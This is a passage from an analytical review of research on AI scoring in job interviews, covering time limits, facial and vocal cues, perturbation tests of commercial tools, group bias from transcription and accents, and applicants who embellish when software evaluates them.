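Answers in recorded interviews run long partly because nobody nods or asks the next question. About 80% of these participants signalled that they had finished and then carried on talking at least once, and a third did so on all three questions. People high in emotionality, a HEXACO trait that includes anxiety, were somewhat more likely to do it. One team of human coders rated the answers up to the first ending, and another rated the whole answers. The shorter versions got higher ratings for performance and persuasiveness. The second team may have been stricter, but it is doubtful that the extra talk helped. It would still raise the score in a model with a positive weight on word count.

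The employer's settings affect answer length too. Orji and a colleague randomly assigned 185 students to a limit of one, three or five minutes per question in a mock interview for an assistant manager's job. Two trained assistants rated relevance, clarity and competence without knowing each person's time limit.

| Time limit | Average speaking time | Standard deviation of speaking time | Average performance rating (1–5) |
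|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 55 seconds | 6 seconds | 3.00 |
| Three minutes | 127 seconds | 40 seconds | 3.40 |
| Five minutes | 136 seconds | 51 seconds | 3.15 |

Because assignment was random, the three groups should have had similar personalities. The 72-second difference in speaking time between the first two groups came from a setting on the interview platform, and equals 1.8 standard deviations in the three-minute group. If a vendor trained a model on three-minute answers and an employer then set a one-minute limit, nearly all the applicants would have unusually short speaking times compared with the training data.

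If the employer only ranks applicants, a shift that affects everyone equally doesn't change the ranking. But the time limit also changes what word count measures. Almost everybody filled the time when they had one minute, so differences in word count would come mainly from how fast people spoke, whereas with three minutes they would also come from how much people chose to say.

Human ratings also varied with the time limit and were highest at three minutes. The limit affected ratings of relevance and clarity but had no statistically significant effect on ratings of competence, which is desirable because a time limit doesn't change how competent an applicant is. People who spoke longer generally received higher ratings, but the study did not randomly assign speaking time, so it doesn't show that an applicant could raise a rating by padding an answer.

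The wording of a question can also change the language cues in an answer. In another of Orji's experiments, with 274 participants, half the questions asked about a time when the person had handled something "at your best". This wording raised human ratings of performance and led people to use more emotional language, both positive and negative. In two of the three emotional stability models built by Hickman and colleagues, negative emotion words lowered the applicant's score. With a model like these, an employer who adopted the new wording could therefore get better answers but lower emotional stability scores.

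### Reading inner states from faces

Facial cues have drawn the most criticism. The best-known scientific objection comes from a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, which Hickman and colleagues cite. Barrett's team argues that people express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations, and that the same facial movement can accompany different emotions. For example, a person may scowl because they are angry, concentrating or facing a bright window.

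Even a real association between an expression and an emotion may be too weak to use on individuals. In a hypothetical applicant pool, 30% are anxious, and 50% of the anxious applicants and 25% of the others press their lips together. Of those who press their lips together, 46% (0.15/0.325) are anxious. The expression raises the chance of anxiety from 30% to 46%, but software that labelled these applicants anxious would be wrong more often than right.

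Personality scoring then requires inferring a lasting trait from a passing emotion. An applicant who is anxious during an interview may be anxious in general, or may be anxious because they have been out of work for six months.

Hickman and colleagues used raw muscle movements, which avoids building a fixed emotional meaning into the cue, but the difficulty returns when someone has to explain why the cue belongs in the model. They defend the lip cue for emotional stability by arguing that stretched lips are associated with fear, and that stretching and parting them together suggests tension while speaking. Barrett and colleagues question this kind of interpretation. However, the cue's weight was low in all three models.

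HireVue was the most prominent vendor to score faces. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, the company said that facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of an applicant's score. EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, that the assessments were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. About a year later, in January 2021, HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis.

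HireVue explained its removal of visual analysis mostly in terms of prediction. The company says in a statement that it removed the feature from all new assessments early in 2020, after internal research showed that advances in language processing had greatly increased the predictive power of applicants' words. Maurer (2021), reporting for SHRM, gives the date as March 2020 and quotes the company's conclusion that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value to the assessments". HireVue also acknowledged the public outcry and, as EPIC (2021) reported, said that the technology "wasn't worth the concern". The research and the pressure came at about the same time, so it is hard to know how much each contributed to the decision.

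HireVue's finding is believable because it matches the later result for cognitive ability. It is also compatible with the earlier range of 10% to 30%. If friendly people both smile and say friendly things, a model can give smiling substantial weight and lose almost no accuracy when the developer removes it, because the words contain much of the same information. But the finding concerns accuracy in predicting whatever labels HireVue used. Barrett's argument is different and would apply even if facial cues improved the predictions, because they might do so by reproducing raters' mistakes about faces.

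After HireVue stopped analyzing faces, its assessments at first still used more than applicants' words. Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that HireVue still used intonation, and Fortune (2021) found in June that its assessments still considered speech as well as word choice. Leutner, Liff and colleagues' account of HireVue's methods, published that year, describes cues taken from the transcript, so practice may have been changing or may have differed between products.

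### Changing one thing and scoring again

When the score is a weighted sum of cues, the effect of editing an answer is

change in score = Σ b × (change in x)

summed over every cue that the edit affects. Darkening a video, for example, might change dozens of facial measurements slightly. Inspecting the weights one at a time could miss the combined effect, but rescoring the video measures it directly. The method also works for commercial products and language models whose workings the tester can't see.

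If an edit to an interview has no bearing on the construct but changes the score, the score contains construct-irrelevant variance. The edited feature must not express the trait, so using the same applicant in both versions isn't enough. For example, adding the sentence "I checked the figures twice" doesn't make an applicant more conscientious, but it is relevant evidence, so a good scorer should respond to it. It is easy to argue that the brightness of a video doesn't express the trait, but harder to argue this about the way somebody phrases an answer.

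A negative result is less informative. If glasses make no difference, a hat still might.

### Glasses, a headscarf and a bookshelf

In 2021 journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, tested software from Retorio, a Munich company that scored the Big Five from video. The broadcaster's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes how the team produced several hundred clips, changing one factor at a time. In one set, an actress answered interview questions in different outfits, keeping her words and manner the same. In the other, video producers digitally altered recordings of a varied group of people.

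The results, as described in Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, were as follows:

- When the actress wore glasses, her conscientiousness score fell.
- When she wore a headscarf, her neuroticism score fell a lot.
- Adding a bookshelf or a picture behind an Asian participant made him seem much more conscientious and considerably less neurotic than he did in front of a plain background.
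- Darkening a Black woman's video lowered her agreeableness score and raised her neuroticism score.
- Changes to the sound had little effect, although the company said that its software analysed voices too.

The digital edits are stronger evidence than the outfit changes. Even a skilled actress can't repeat an answer exactly, so some of the difference in scores between outfits could come from a slightly warmer tone or a longer pause. Recording several takes in the same outfit would show how much scores vary by accident. Digitally adding a bookshelf leaves the face, words and voice unchanged, so the performance can't explain the change in score.

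The bookshelf is weak evidence of personality at best. Organised people may keep tidier rooms, but applicants also choose where to sit to get better wifi or to be away from their children, and many video programs can add a virtual bookshelf. There is no similar reason to treat a darkened video as evidence of personality.

The main limitation is that, although the test used several hundred clips, each finding that Inverse describes concerns one person. A bookshelf might raise scores for most applicants, or it might have interacted with something about this participant's clothes or lighting. The test shows that backgrounds could change Retorio's scores in 2021, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how much they changed scores across a typical group of applicants.

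The size of the effect matters because most assessments contain some contamination. Suppose a bookshelf in the background raises conscientiousness scores by half a standard deviation, and half the applicants have one, independently of everything else that affects the score. A feature that a proportion p of applicants have, and that raises scores by d standard deviations, accounts for p(1 − p)d² of the variance, which here is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. The other 94% could still reflect the trait. But if scores follow a bell curve, an average applicant who moved in front of a bookshelf would rise from the 50th to about the 69th percentile, which could easily decide whether they get an interview with a person.

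Retorio replied that such factors are taken into account "just like in a normal job interview". In saying so, the company accepted that appearance affects the score. That would be a good defence of a product that claimed only to predict interviewers' impressions, but Retorio presented its scores as personality traits. Its co-founder Christoph Hohenberger later told MIT Technology Review that he didn't know the details of the journalists' methods, and that the software assisted people and was not an automatic filter. The point about assisting people is a reasonable one about how much harm a contaminated score does, but it doesn't address whether the score measures personality.

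### Human raters and backgrounds

Retorio's comparison with ordinary interviews is partly right. In *How different backgrounds in video interviews can bias evaluations of applicants* (Basch, Roulin and colleagues, 2024), a German sample of 222 people evaluated an applicant in a recorded interview. The video background contained signs of affiliation with Islam, signs of homosexuality, or neither. The signs of Islam lowered ratings of competence but did not affect ratings of warmth or interview performance. The signs of homosexuality had no overall effect.

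Backgrounds can affect human judgement, but in this experiment they did not change the interview rating. Basch and colleagues report that earlier research on backgrounds has had mixed results. These findings don't show whether people or Retorio's software were more easily swayed, because nobody tested both on the same videos with the same edits. Such a study would be useful and would not be difficult to run.

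The effects on human ratings also depended on the rater. People with negative attitudes towards homosexuality gave the homosexual applicant lower ratings, even though there was no effect on average. An employer can reduce this kind of bias by using several interviewers with different views. Software with fixed weights applies the same adjustment to every applicant at every employer that uses the model. But a developer who finds the problem can correct it for all of them at once, for example by cropping out the background before scoring.

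### German answers to an English interview

MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found* describes a cruder alteration, in which the journalists removed everything relevant from the answer. They advertised a fake job for an office administrator and researcher with two vendors, MyInterview and Curious Thing, and selected the traits of an ideal candidate. One of the journalists, Hilke Schellmann, then applied.

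Curious Thing interviewed her by phone. When she answered normally, the software scored her English competence 8.5 out of 9. She then retook the interview, answering each question by reading from the German Wikipedia entry on psychometrics, and scored 6 out of 9. A repeat gave the same result.

The score fell, so something that changed between the two interviews must have affected it. But the recordings contained no English for the software to assess, so it should have given the lowest possible score or reported that it couldn't score the answer. A 6 might be very low by the standards of Curious Thing's applicants, so the result doesn't show that two-thirds of the score is irrelevant. The company's co-founder, Han Xu, called the result a valuable data point and said that nobody had tested the system in German before, which suggests that the company hadn't checked what happened when applicants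 gave unusable answers.

MyInterview scored applicants' Big Five traits from video. When Schellmann read the same German text, the software returned a personality profile and rated her a 73% match for the job, which put her in the top half of the people the journalists had asked to apply. Its transcript had turned the German into English nonsense, beginning "So humidity is desk a beat-up."

Clayton Donnelly, a psychologist working with MyInterview, said the software had taken her personality from her voice, not the content. Using the voice could in principle be legitimate, because a person may sound outgoing in any language, and vocal cues had over a third of the weight in Hickman and colleagues' extraversion models. But a voice reading an encyclopedia aloud is poor evidence of how the speaker behaves at work. If Donnelly's explanation is right, the employer's carefully chosen questions contributed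 little to her result. Fred Oswald, an organisational psychologist at Rice University, objected more broadly that intonation isn't a reliable indicator of personality and has no place in hiring.

The test involved one applicant, one text and a handful of interviews, and a real applicant would rarely do this. The finding is still serious, because a system that gives nonsense a normal-looking score will probably do the same when a bad connection or a transcription failure ruins a genuine answer, and the recruiter would get no warning.

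This test and the Retorio test both used software from 2021, so neither shows how the companies' current products behave. An employer could repeat both tests in an afternoon before buying, with its own staff acting as applicants.

### Rewording an answer

When a language model reads only a transcript, researchers can test it by rewording the answer while keeping its content. Alsayed did this in 2026 with the set of 540 artificial answers, which included standard, conversational and concise versions of each scenario. The scorer recommended that the employer advance the applicant, not advance the applicant, or defer the decision.

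The main count comes from an early stage with 108 of the answers. It covers 27 sets of three versions that AI annotators had judged equivalent and that had consistent reference decisions. A scorer that gave marks from 1 to 4 on each criterion made the same recommendation for all three versions in 23 sets. A scorer that first classified the evidence as positive, negative or insufficient did so in 25. This difference is too small to favour either scorer. With only 27 sets, the underlying rates of inconsistency could be anywhere from about 6% to 32% for the first scorer and 2% to 23% for the second.

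In one inconsistent set, the answer was about duplicate orders possibly caused by repeated requests to a computer system. The evidence-based scorer advanced one version of the applicant and rejected the other two.

The final stage, with 216 new answers, gave similar results. Of 46 sets judged equivalent, six (13%) had mixed recommendations. Alsayed doesn't give the number of mixed sets directly, but it can be worked out from the decisions that a consistency rule withheld. In five of the six, the scorer advanced two versions and deferred the third. A deferral is a milder error than a rejection, provided the employer then reviews the answer properly.

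Recommendations are a coarse way to detect the effect of wording. The scorer that gave marks averaged them across three criteria and advanced anyone with at least 3.0. A drop from 3, 3 and 3 to 3, 3 and 2 lowers the average to 2.67 and turns an advance into a deferral, but a larger drop from 4, 4 and 4 to 3, 3 and 3 leaves the recommendation unchanged. Comparing the marks would also reveal changes that don't affect the recommendation.

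The edits may also have changed relevant content. The model that wrote the answers was instructed to keep the substance the same, but the annotators judged 46 of the 144 sets in the later two stages not to be equivalent. A concise version may omit a detail that the rubric requires, and a lower score is then correct. Some sets that the annotators accepted may have the same problem. Alsayed says that the recorded decisions don't establish whether the changes came from sensitivity to language, different readings of the evidence or annotation mistakes.

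The two versions may also get different recommendations by chance. A tester could check this by scoring each version ten times. If the standard version advanced all ten times and the concise version only four, the wording would be the likely reason. If both advanced about seven times, the scorer would be inconsistent, but there would be little reason to think the wording mattered.

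## Group comparisons: accent, culture, disability, race and gender

If a bookshelf or a reworded sentence can change one applicant's score, a feature that many members of a group share could change the scores of the whole group. Researchers look for this by comparing groups, but the comparisons are easy to misread because people use "bias" to mean three different things.

Groups can be compared on average scores, measurement bias or adverse impact. Measurement bias exists when people with the same level of the trait being measured systematically receive different scores depending on their group. Adverse impact is a gap in selection rates, as when 30% of men but 20% of women reach the next round.

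Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, use height to distinguish group differences from bias. A tape measure isn't biased just because it shows that men are taller on average.

Traits are harder, because there is no tape measure. Suppose software scores agreeableness with a standard deviation of 10 in each of two groups, and a researcher somehow knows everyone's true level:

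| Case | True averages (A, B) | Error in group B's scores | Reported averages (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 45 | None | 50, 45 |
| 2 | 50, 50 | 5 points too low | 50, 45 |
| 3 | 50, 55 | 5 points too low | 50, 50 |

The software in case 3 looks fair because the averages match, but a member of group B with a true level of 60 gets 55 and ranks below a member of group A at 57. Cases 1 and 2 produce the same scores, so an employer who sees only the scores can't tell that the software is biased in case 2 but not in case 1.

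Adverse impact also depends on how selective the employer is. If scores follow a bell curve around the reported averages of 50 for group A and 45 for group B, a cutoff that passes 90% of group A passes 78% of group B, a ratio of .87. The ratio falls to .37 when the cutoff passes only 10% of group A, because under 4% of group B then passes. American regulators treat a ratio below .80 as a warning sign (the four-fifths rule), so the same software could pass that check at one employer and fail it at a more selective one.

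### Measurement invariance

A score has measurement invariance if, among people with the same level of the trait, group membership makes no difference to the scores they tend to get. For a score S, a trait T and a group G, this means

P(S | T, G) = P(S | T)

If the score rises in a straight line with the trait, each group has its own line:

S = a + bT + e

Invariance requires a, b and the spread of the errors e to be the same in both groups. If a is lower in one group, everyone in that group loses the same number of points. If b is lower, the score responds less to the trait, so the group's strongest applicants score too low and its weakest too high, though the group's average may not change.

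Psychologists usually test a questionnaire for invariance by checking whether the same items go together in both groups, then whether each item is related to the trait equally strongly in both groups, and finally whether people at the same trait level give the same average answer to each item. In an interview, the scores on separate questions can serve as the items. The test would then detect a single question with an idiom that second-language speakers misunderstand.

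An item-level bias analysis would probably miss a penalty for accent. The penalty lowers scores on every spoken answer, so the analysis treats it as a real difference in the trait. Detecting it requires evidence from outside the interview. Most studies instead compare scores with ratings from people who watched the recordings, which can reveal bias the model added but not bias the raters already had.

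### Gender and the type of cue

Booth and colleagues made this comparison for gender. They recorded 511 students answering six questions for a hypothetical job, and at least three trained raters judged each student. They then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the ratings from each student's words, voice and face. The table gives the gap between men and women in standard deviations. It also gives the selection ratio if an employer took the top 10%, which is the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's.

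| Construct | Gap in raters' ratings | Gap in model's scores | Selection ratio, ratings | Selection ratio, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.09 (women higher) | 0.49 (women higher) | .84 | .36 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.34 (women higher) | 0.61 (women higher) | .36 | .14 |
| Emotional stability | 0.36 (men higher) | 0.66 (men higher) | .57 | .31 |
| Openness | 0.13 (women higher) | 0.39 (women higher) | .92 | .32 |
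| Perceived intelligence | 0.06 (women higher) | 0.29 (women higher) | .64 | .64 |
| Hireability | 0.11 (women higher) | 0.37 (women higher) | 1.00 | .70 |

(Agreeableness is missing because the model could hardly predict it at all.)

The model widened every gap, although the researchers had not given it anyone's gender. It could infer gender from cues such as vocal pitch. As Booth and colleagues suspected, some of the widening comes from the narrower spread of the model's scores, which ran from about 3 to 6, while the ratings ran from 1 to 7. When scores are less spread out, the same gap in points is larger in standard deviations. If the standard deviation halved along with the range, the gaps in points for conscientiousness and emotional stability would be about the same, but the extraversion gap would still have more than doubled. The explanation makes little difference to an employer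 who ranks applicants, because ranking depends on the gap relative to the spread.

The selection ratios are much less stable than the gaps. For hireability, the published rates imply that about 36 women and 15 men made the top 10%. Replacing two of those women with men would have raised the ratio above .80.

A companion paper, *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning* (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2021), examined which cues were responsible for the bias. It had 733 participants, probably including many of the same people, and its models predicted only hireability. Models using verbal cues alone were the least biased by gender. Adding voice and face made the predictions only marginally more accurate and increased the bias.

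They then tried two remedies. The first, gender-norming, expresses each cue relative to the average for the applicant's own gender, so a woman's pitch counts as high only if it is high for a woman. This hid gender in the vocal and visual cues but not in the words. American law has also banned this kind of adjustment in hiring since 1991. The second remedy was to repeatedly remove the cues that revealed the most about gender. This nearly eliminated the bias, except in models that used only visual cues, but it reduced accuracy somewhat. The best balance between bias and accuracy came from using the remaining cues of all three types, though words alone did almost as well.

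A cue that differs by gender can still be worth keeping if it measures something the job requires. Booth and colleagues give the example of a warehouse job that involves heavy lifting, where strength differs between the sexes but is relevant to the work. A vocal cue could also be worth keeping if it expressed the trait being assessed. The case for dropping pitch from a hireability score is that it added little accuracy.

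These results are from 2021 and cover one kind of model and one comparison. Later studies have mostly examined the transcript, which is sensible now that many products score only words.

### Indian and British transcripts

*Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models treat job seekers in India the same as those in the UK and Ireland. The researchers recruited 100 people from each group, who each recorded answers to five questions for an unspecified professional job. Technical problems reduced the sample to 99 transcripts from India and 95 from the UK and Ireland. After the researchers replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash rated each transcript from 1 to 5 on hireability, positive impression, self-promotion and storytelling.

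GPT-4o gave the Indian transcripts lower median ratings on all four measures: hireability (2.75 against 3.25), positive impression (2.50 against 3.33), self-promotion (2.50 against 2.75) and storytelling (2.00 against 3.00). Gemini's ratings showed the same pattern except on self-promotion, where the difference was not significant. These gaps are large. The test statistics imply that, in a random pair with one transcript from each country, the Indian one would get the higher GPT-4o hireability rating only about 24% of the time, counting ties as half.

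Rao and colleagues also tested whether language style explained the gap. They predicted the ratings from country and five language measures: average sentence length, reading ease, lexical diversity (different words divided by total words), and the rates of hedging words such as "maybe" and assertive words such as "clearly". With the language measures held constant, British transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability and 0.83 higher on storytelling. These measures therefore seem to account for little of the difference between countries.

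They did relate to the ratings, but not quite as the paper describes. Rao and colleagues conclude that the models reward sophisticated vocabulary and penalise long sentences, and suggest that this hurts speakers of formal Indian English. But the reading-ease formula already includes sentence length:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word

In the hireability equation, the coefficients are −0.014 for sentence length and −0.016 for reading ease. An extra word per sentence also lowers reading ease by 1.015, which raises the rating by 0.016 and nearly cancels the direct effect of sentence length. The two effects nearly cancel for the other three attributes too. The remaining effect is that longer words go with higher ratings, by about 0.14 points of hireability for an extra 0.1 syllables per word.

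The result for lexical diversity is also ambiguous. Higher diversity went with lower ratings for self-promotion and storytelling, but the researchers didn't control for length. People repeat common words more as they go on talking, so longer answers tend to have lower diversity, and the models may simply have given longer answers higher ratings.

The main difficulty is that the two groups differed in much more than culture. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23 at the researchers' own university. The British participants came from Prolific, a research recruitment website. Half of them were 30 or older, and all had English as a first language. People with ten years of work experience have better stories to tell, and the gap between the groups was widest in storytelling. Whisper, the speech recogniser, may also have made more mistakes with the Indian recordings. In a check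 of 30% of the transcripts, most errors were in names, which the researchers had replaced, but they acknowledge that subtler errors may remain.

The study also had no human ratings of the same interviews. It shows a difference in average scores, which could be case 1 or case 2 in the earlier table. To help distinguish these cases, recruiters from both countries could have rated the transcripts, ideally transcripts of students of the same age. Researchers could also rewrite British answers in Indian English, with the events unchanged, and score both versions.

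In their one controlled test, Rao and colleagues gave each of 50 Indian transcripts eight different names, covering every combination of male or female, North or South Indian, and upper or lower caste. GPT-4o's ratings did not differ significantly by region or caste. Gender had small effects on ratings of hireability and positive impression, but these disappeared in follow-up comparisons. This is mildly reassuring about caste and gender within India, but the test doesn't explain the gap with the UK because all the names were Indian.

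### Speech-recognition errors

The usual measure of transcription accuracy is the word error rate:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words actually spoken

*Lost in Transcription* (Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman, 2026) tested seven popular transcription services on short talks by four Indian entrepreneurs, read in clean AI-generated voices with Indian and American accents. Google Meet had the highest average word error rate (WER), .31, which would mean about 62 errors in a 200-word interview answer.

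Speech recognition error rates differ between groups of speakers. Southwell, Cholendiran, D'Mello and colleagues found that Whisper was less accurate for Black tutors than for white tutors. Newer recognisers have not reliably fixed this. They do well on mainstream American English, but a new version can be less accurate than the old one for a minority accent.

Transcription errors affect scores in different ways. A deletion shortens the answer, which lowers the score in any model with a positive weight on word count. A substitution doesn't change the word count but may turn "helped" into "held", so the applicant loses credit for a word that raises the agreeableness score. A language model may recover the intended word from context, or it may score the garbled sentence as unclear thinking. WER counts all errors equally, although losing the "not" in "I did not miss the deadline" matters far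 more than losing an "um".

Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection* that biased transcripts mostly did not produce biased interview scores. They transcribed two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people, by hand and with four automatic methods, then trained and tested scoring models on each version. They compared second-language with other English speakers, people of colour with white people (and Black people separately), and men with women. The commercial speech recognisers were significantly biased in nearly all the comparisons, but the interview scores showed no meaningful measurement bias. The scores' correlations with human ratings were similar across groups, and the gaps between groups were about the same in the scores as in the ratings.

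This is probably because the scores add up hundreds of cues, so scattered errors that raise a score partly cancel those that lower it. The finding is good evidence that moderate error rates do little harm to trained scoring models on average, and it weakens the common argument that unequal transcription must mean unequal scores. It leaves the question open for language-model scorers, which process sentences instead of counting words. Because human ratings were the standard, any prejudice against accents among the raters would not have counted as bias.

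Transcription errors can also affect a score or a hiring decision by changing how people rate a speaker. Kadoma and colleagues showed 207 American participants one video with accurate subtitles and another with Google Meet's faulty ones. On a five-point scale, speakers averaged 3.9 to 4.0 with accurate subtitles and 3.4 to 3.5 with faulty ones. Viewers rated the same speakers as less clear and less knowledgeable when the subtitles were faulty. Ratings fell equally for both accents, although the American voices may not have sounded fully American. Recruiters who watch recorded interviews with automatic subtitles may therefore give lower ratings to applicants whose speech the software transcribes badly, and a model trained on those ratings could learn to do the same.

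### Deaf, autistic and speech-impaired applicants

In a 2024 study, several speech recognisers got about half of deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers' words wrong on average, according to an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) legal complaint discussed below. Errors are much less likely to cancel out at that rate.

Ordinary validation studies are unlikely to detect a scoring error that affects only a small group. Suppose that 3 applicants in a sample of 1,000 have a deaf accent and that the software scores each of them two standard deviations too low. The error would account for only about 1% of the variance in scores, so the correlation with human ratings would hardly change. A separate comparison for the group would be almost meaningless with only three people. To detect the error, vendors would have to recruit deaf participants deliberately.

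People who stutter face a related problem even with a perfect transcript. They may speak more slowly and pause more, and Hickman and colleagues' 2021 extraversion models rewarded fast speech and a high word count. These applicants could therefore score lower for reasons unrelated to how sociable they are. A one-minute limit would make this worse, since a fluent speaker can say more in that time.

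For autistic applicants, the concern is mostly about facial expression. A model that rewards variable smiling would give a lower score to someone whose face moves little, whatever their trait level. Direct evidence from interview scores is scarce. In October 2026 the ACLU asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, a company that sells hiring tests. According to the ACLU (2026), the complaint centres on Emotify, a test in which applicants match facial expressions to emotions, and which the ACLU argues closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism. The complaint also raises concerns about Criteria's AI video interviews, but its allegation about autism is based on Emotify, which does not score interviews.

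The best-known case about an interview is the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination*, filed in March 2025 against HireVue and Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax. The applicant, D.K., is a deaf Indigenous woman who speaks with a deaf accent. She had worked for Intuit for five tax seasons and had received bonuses each year and praise for her communication. Her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion.

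According to the *Complaint of Discrimination*, D.K. asked for human captioning during her HireVue interview. Intuit replied that the software had subtitles, but when she started there was no option to turn them on, so she relied on her browser's less accurate automatic captions. Intuit rejected her in August 2024. An email the next month advised her to give "more concise and direct answers" and to "practice active listening". The ACLU argues that HireVue's software probably misheard her and scored her lower as a result.

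HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive, a trade news site, that the complaint was based on a mistaken assumption because "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit called the allegations entirely without merit and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

If Friedman is right, no software scored D.K.'s interview, and the dispute is about captions and how people judged her answers. The ACLU's evidence that software scored her is indirect. D.K. inferred it from the email's return address and generic language, and the complaint contains no score or transcript.

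A different allegation in the complaint is more informative about measurement. In an earlier job at Intuit, D.K. answered customers' calls while software checked how closely she followed a script. The software reported that she was departing from the script when she wasn't, because it couldn't recognise all her words. Customers rated her highly. If the account is accurate, she followed the script but got a low score because of her accent, which is measurement bias. Interview studies usually lack this kind of outside evidence that a score is wrong. The ACLU says Intuit responded by moving her from phone calls to text chat.

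The complaint went to the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Public Justice, a legal group that is also representing her, lists no outcome on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, and no decision had become public by early December 2026.

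## Behavioural experiments: applicants who adapt to being scored by AI

Applicants who know or suspect that software will score them may answer differently. If they do, their scores depend partly on what they think will score well. Group comparisons take the answers as given, so they do not examine this effect. Under the *Standards*, studies that do examine it provide evidence about response processes.

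A cue can become uninformative even if the software doesn't change. Suppose half of applicants are organised, and 40% of them mention a deadline, compared with 20% of the rest. An applicant who mentions one then has a two-in-three chance of being organised. If interview coaches teach applicants to mention deadlines and 90% of both groups do so, that chance drops to one in two, but the model still gives deadlines the same weight.

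Adapting changes the ranking only if some applicants do it more than others. Suppose that honest answers would produce scores with a standard deviation of 1 that correlate .50 with the trait. Suppose also that adapting raises scores by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that this gain is unrelated to the trait or the honest score. The correlation with the trait then falls to .50/√1.25, or .45, a loss that a validation study could easily miss. But if the scores follow a bell curve and the employer shortlists the top 10%, the average gain among shortlisted applicants will be about 0.8 standard deviations above the average gain among all applicants.

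### Embellishing for software

Impression management means trying to control how others see us. It can be honest, as when an applicant makes sure to mention a relevant qualification, or deceptive, which researchers usually call faking. Most applicants fake to some degree, according to *A review of applicant faking in selection interviews* (2020), but the evidence on whether this raises their interview ratings is mixed.

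In *From Opacity to Transparency*, published in *Information Systems Research*, Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues tested whether people fake more when software evaluates them. In their main experiment, 466 people recorded a mock interview for a managerial job. They described a time they had explained something complicated, and said what they would do about a mistake nobody else had noticed. One group expected a human evaluator and another expected AI, with no further details. A third group expected AI and received an explanation of what it would look for. According to the University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?*, the explanation covered facial expressions, verbal sentiment and keywords, and listed teamwork, job-related abilities, work style and personality as the qualities the AI would rate.

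Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how far they had done things such as inventing accomplishments or borrowing other people's experiences. After controls for age, income and other characteristics, those who expected an AI evaluator but got no explanation of it rated themselves 0.45 points higher on this than those who expected a human, and 0.45 points lower on honest self-promotion. Among those who got the explanation, neither rating differed significantly from the human-evaluator group's.

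Lakhiwal told the university that "a lot of embellishment was happening". The averages don't really support this, since even the unexplained-AI group averaged only about 2 out of 7. But people may not admit to everything they make up, and the difference between groups is more informative than the averages themselves.

In a further experiment, 398 participants who had just written a short text for $3 applied for a real $50 job creating a product flyer, with 100 places available. An AI evaluator whose criteria were not explained again increased self-reported embellishment, by 0.42 points. Explaining the criteria again removed most of the increase, but it made no difference when the evaluator was human. This time each interview also went to an outside evaluator, who compared it with the applicant's writing sample and judged how much the applicant was embellishing.

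| Measure | Human evaluator expected | AI expected, unexplained | AI expected, explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's "affinity" score, out of 100 (first experiment) | 56.8 | 61.4 | 56.8 |
| Embellishment as judged by evaluators, out of 7 (job-linked experiment) | 2.92 | 3.55 | 3.05 |
| Interview performance as judged by evaluators, in standard deviations from the average (job-linked experiment) | 0.17 | −0.23 | 0.01 |

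The vendor defines affinity as a measure of traits such as politeness, trustworthiness, compassion and cooperation. So the group that admitted to inventing more scored slightly higher on a measure that includes trustworthiness. The gap of about 4.5 points is roughly a fifth of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant.

The software computed the affinity score from facial expressions alone, so it could hardly have penalised the invented stories. The result is a fair criticism of scoring faces, but it doesn't show that a language model reading the transcript would be as easy to mislead.

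The evidence that people penalise embellishment also has limits. The evaluators could compare each interview with a writing sample, which many recruiters don't have, and *Thou Shalt not Lie!* reports that interviewers generally find faking hard to detect. The unexplained-AI group also became more stressed during the interview, so its lower performance ratings could reflect stress as much as embellishment.

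In these experiments, a general explanation of the criteria made applicants less likely to game them, although employers often worry that it will do the opposite. The explanation still worked when Lakhiwal and colleagues tripled the bonus for a good performance from $4 to $12. It is easy to provide, and it's promising because the countermeasures tested in the three experiments of *Thou Shalt not Lie!* failed. But it left out which keywords raised the score, and a more specific explanation might well have led applicants to recite them.

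Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the set-up. *Do job candidates fake to AI?* (2025) found that AI interviewers increased people's intention to fake by changing their beliefs about whether the interviewer could detect it. Suen and Hung's 2024 study of real applicants, *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces*, found that interface design could raise or lower the use of both honest and deceptive tactics. When Orji gave interviewees information about their evaluator, they used more honest ingratiation, such as expressing sincere enthusiasm for the employer, but no more honest self-promotion.

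### Presenting oneself as analytical

Applicants can also adapt without inventing anything, by choosing which of their qualities to show. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants and found that people emphasise analytical qualities and play down intuition and emotion when they expect AI to assess them. The table gives the main comparisons. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, and r is another measure of effect size, for which .10 is conventionally small.

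| Participants | What they did | Shift towards analytical under AI |
|---|---|---|
| 278 freelancers | Applied for an event-planning job on Upwork, a freelancing website | d = 0.25 |
| 513 | Imagined applying to a college | d = 0.44 |
| 1,166, from a representative US sample | Imagined applying for a job | d = 0.30 |
| 1,138 | Described themselves twice, at least four days apart | d = 0.26 between groups at the first stage |
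| 1,789 | Ranked eight attributes to qualify for a research pool | r = .11 |

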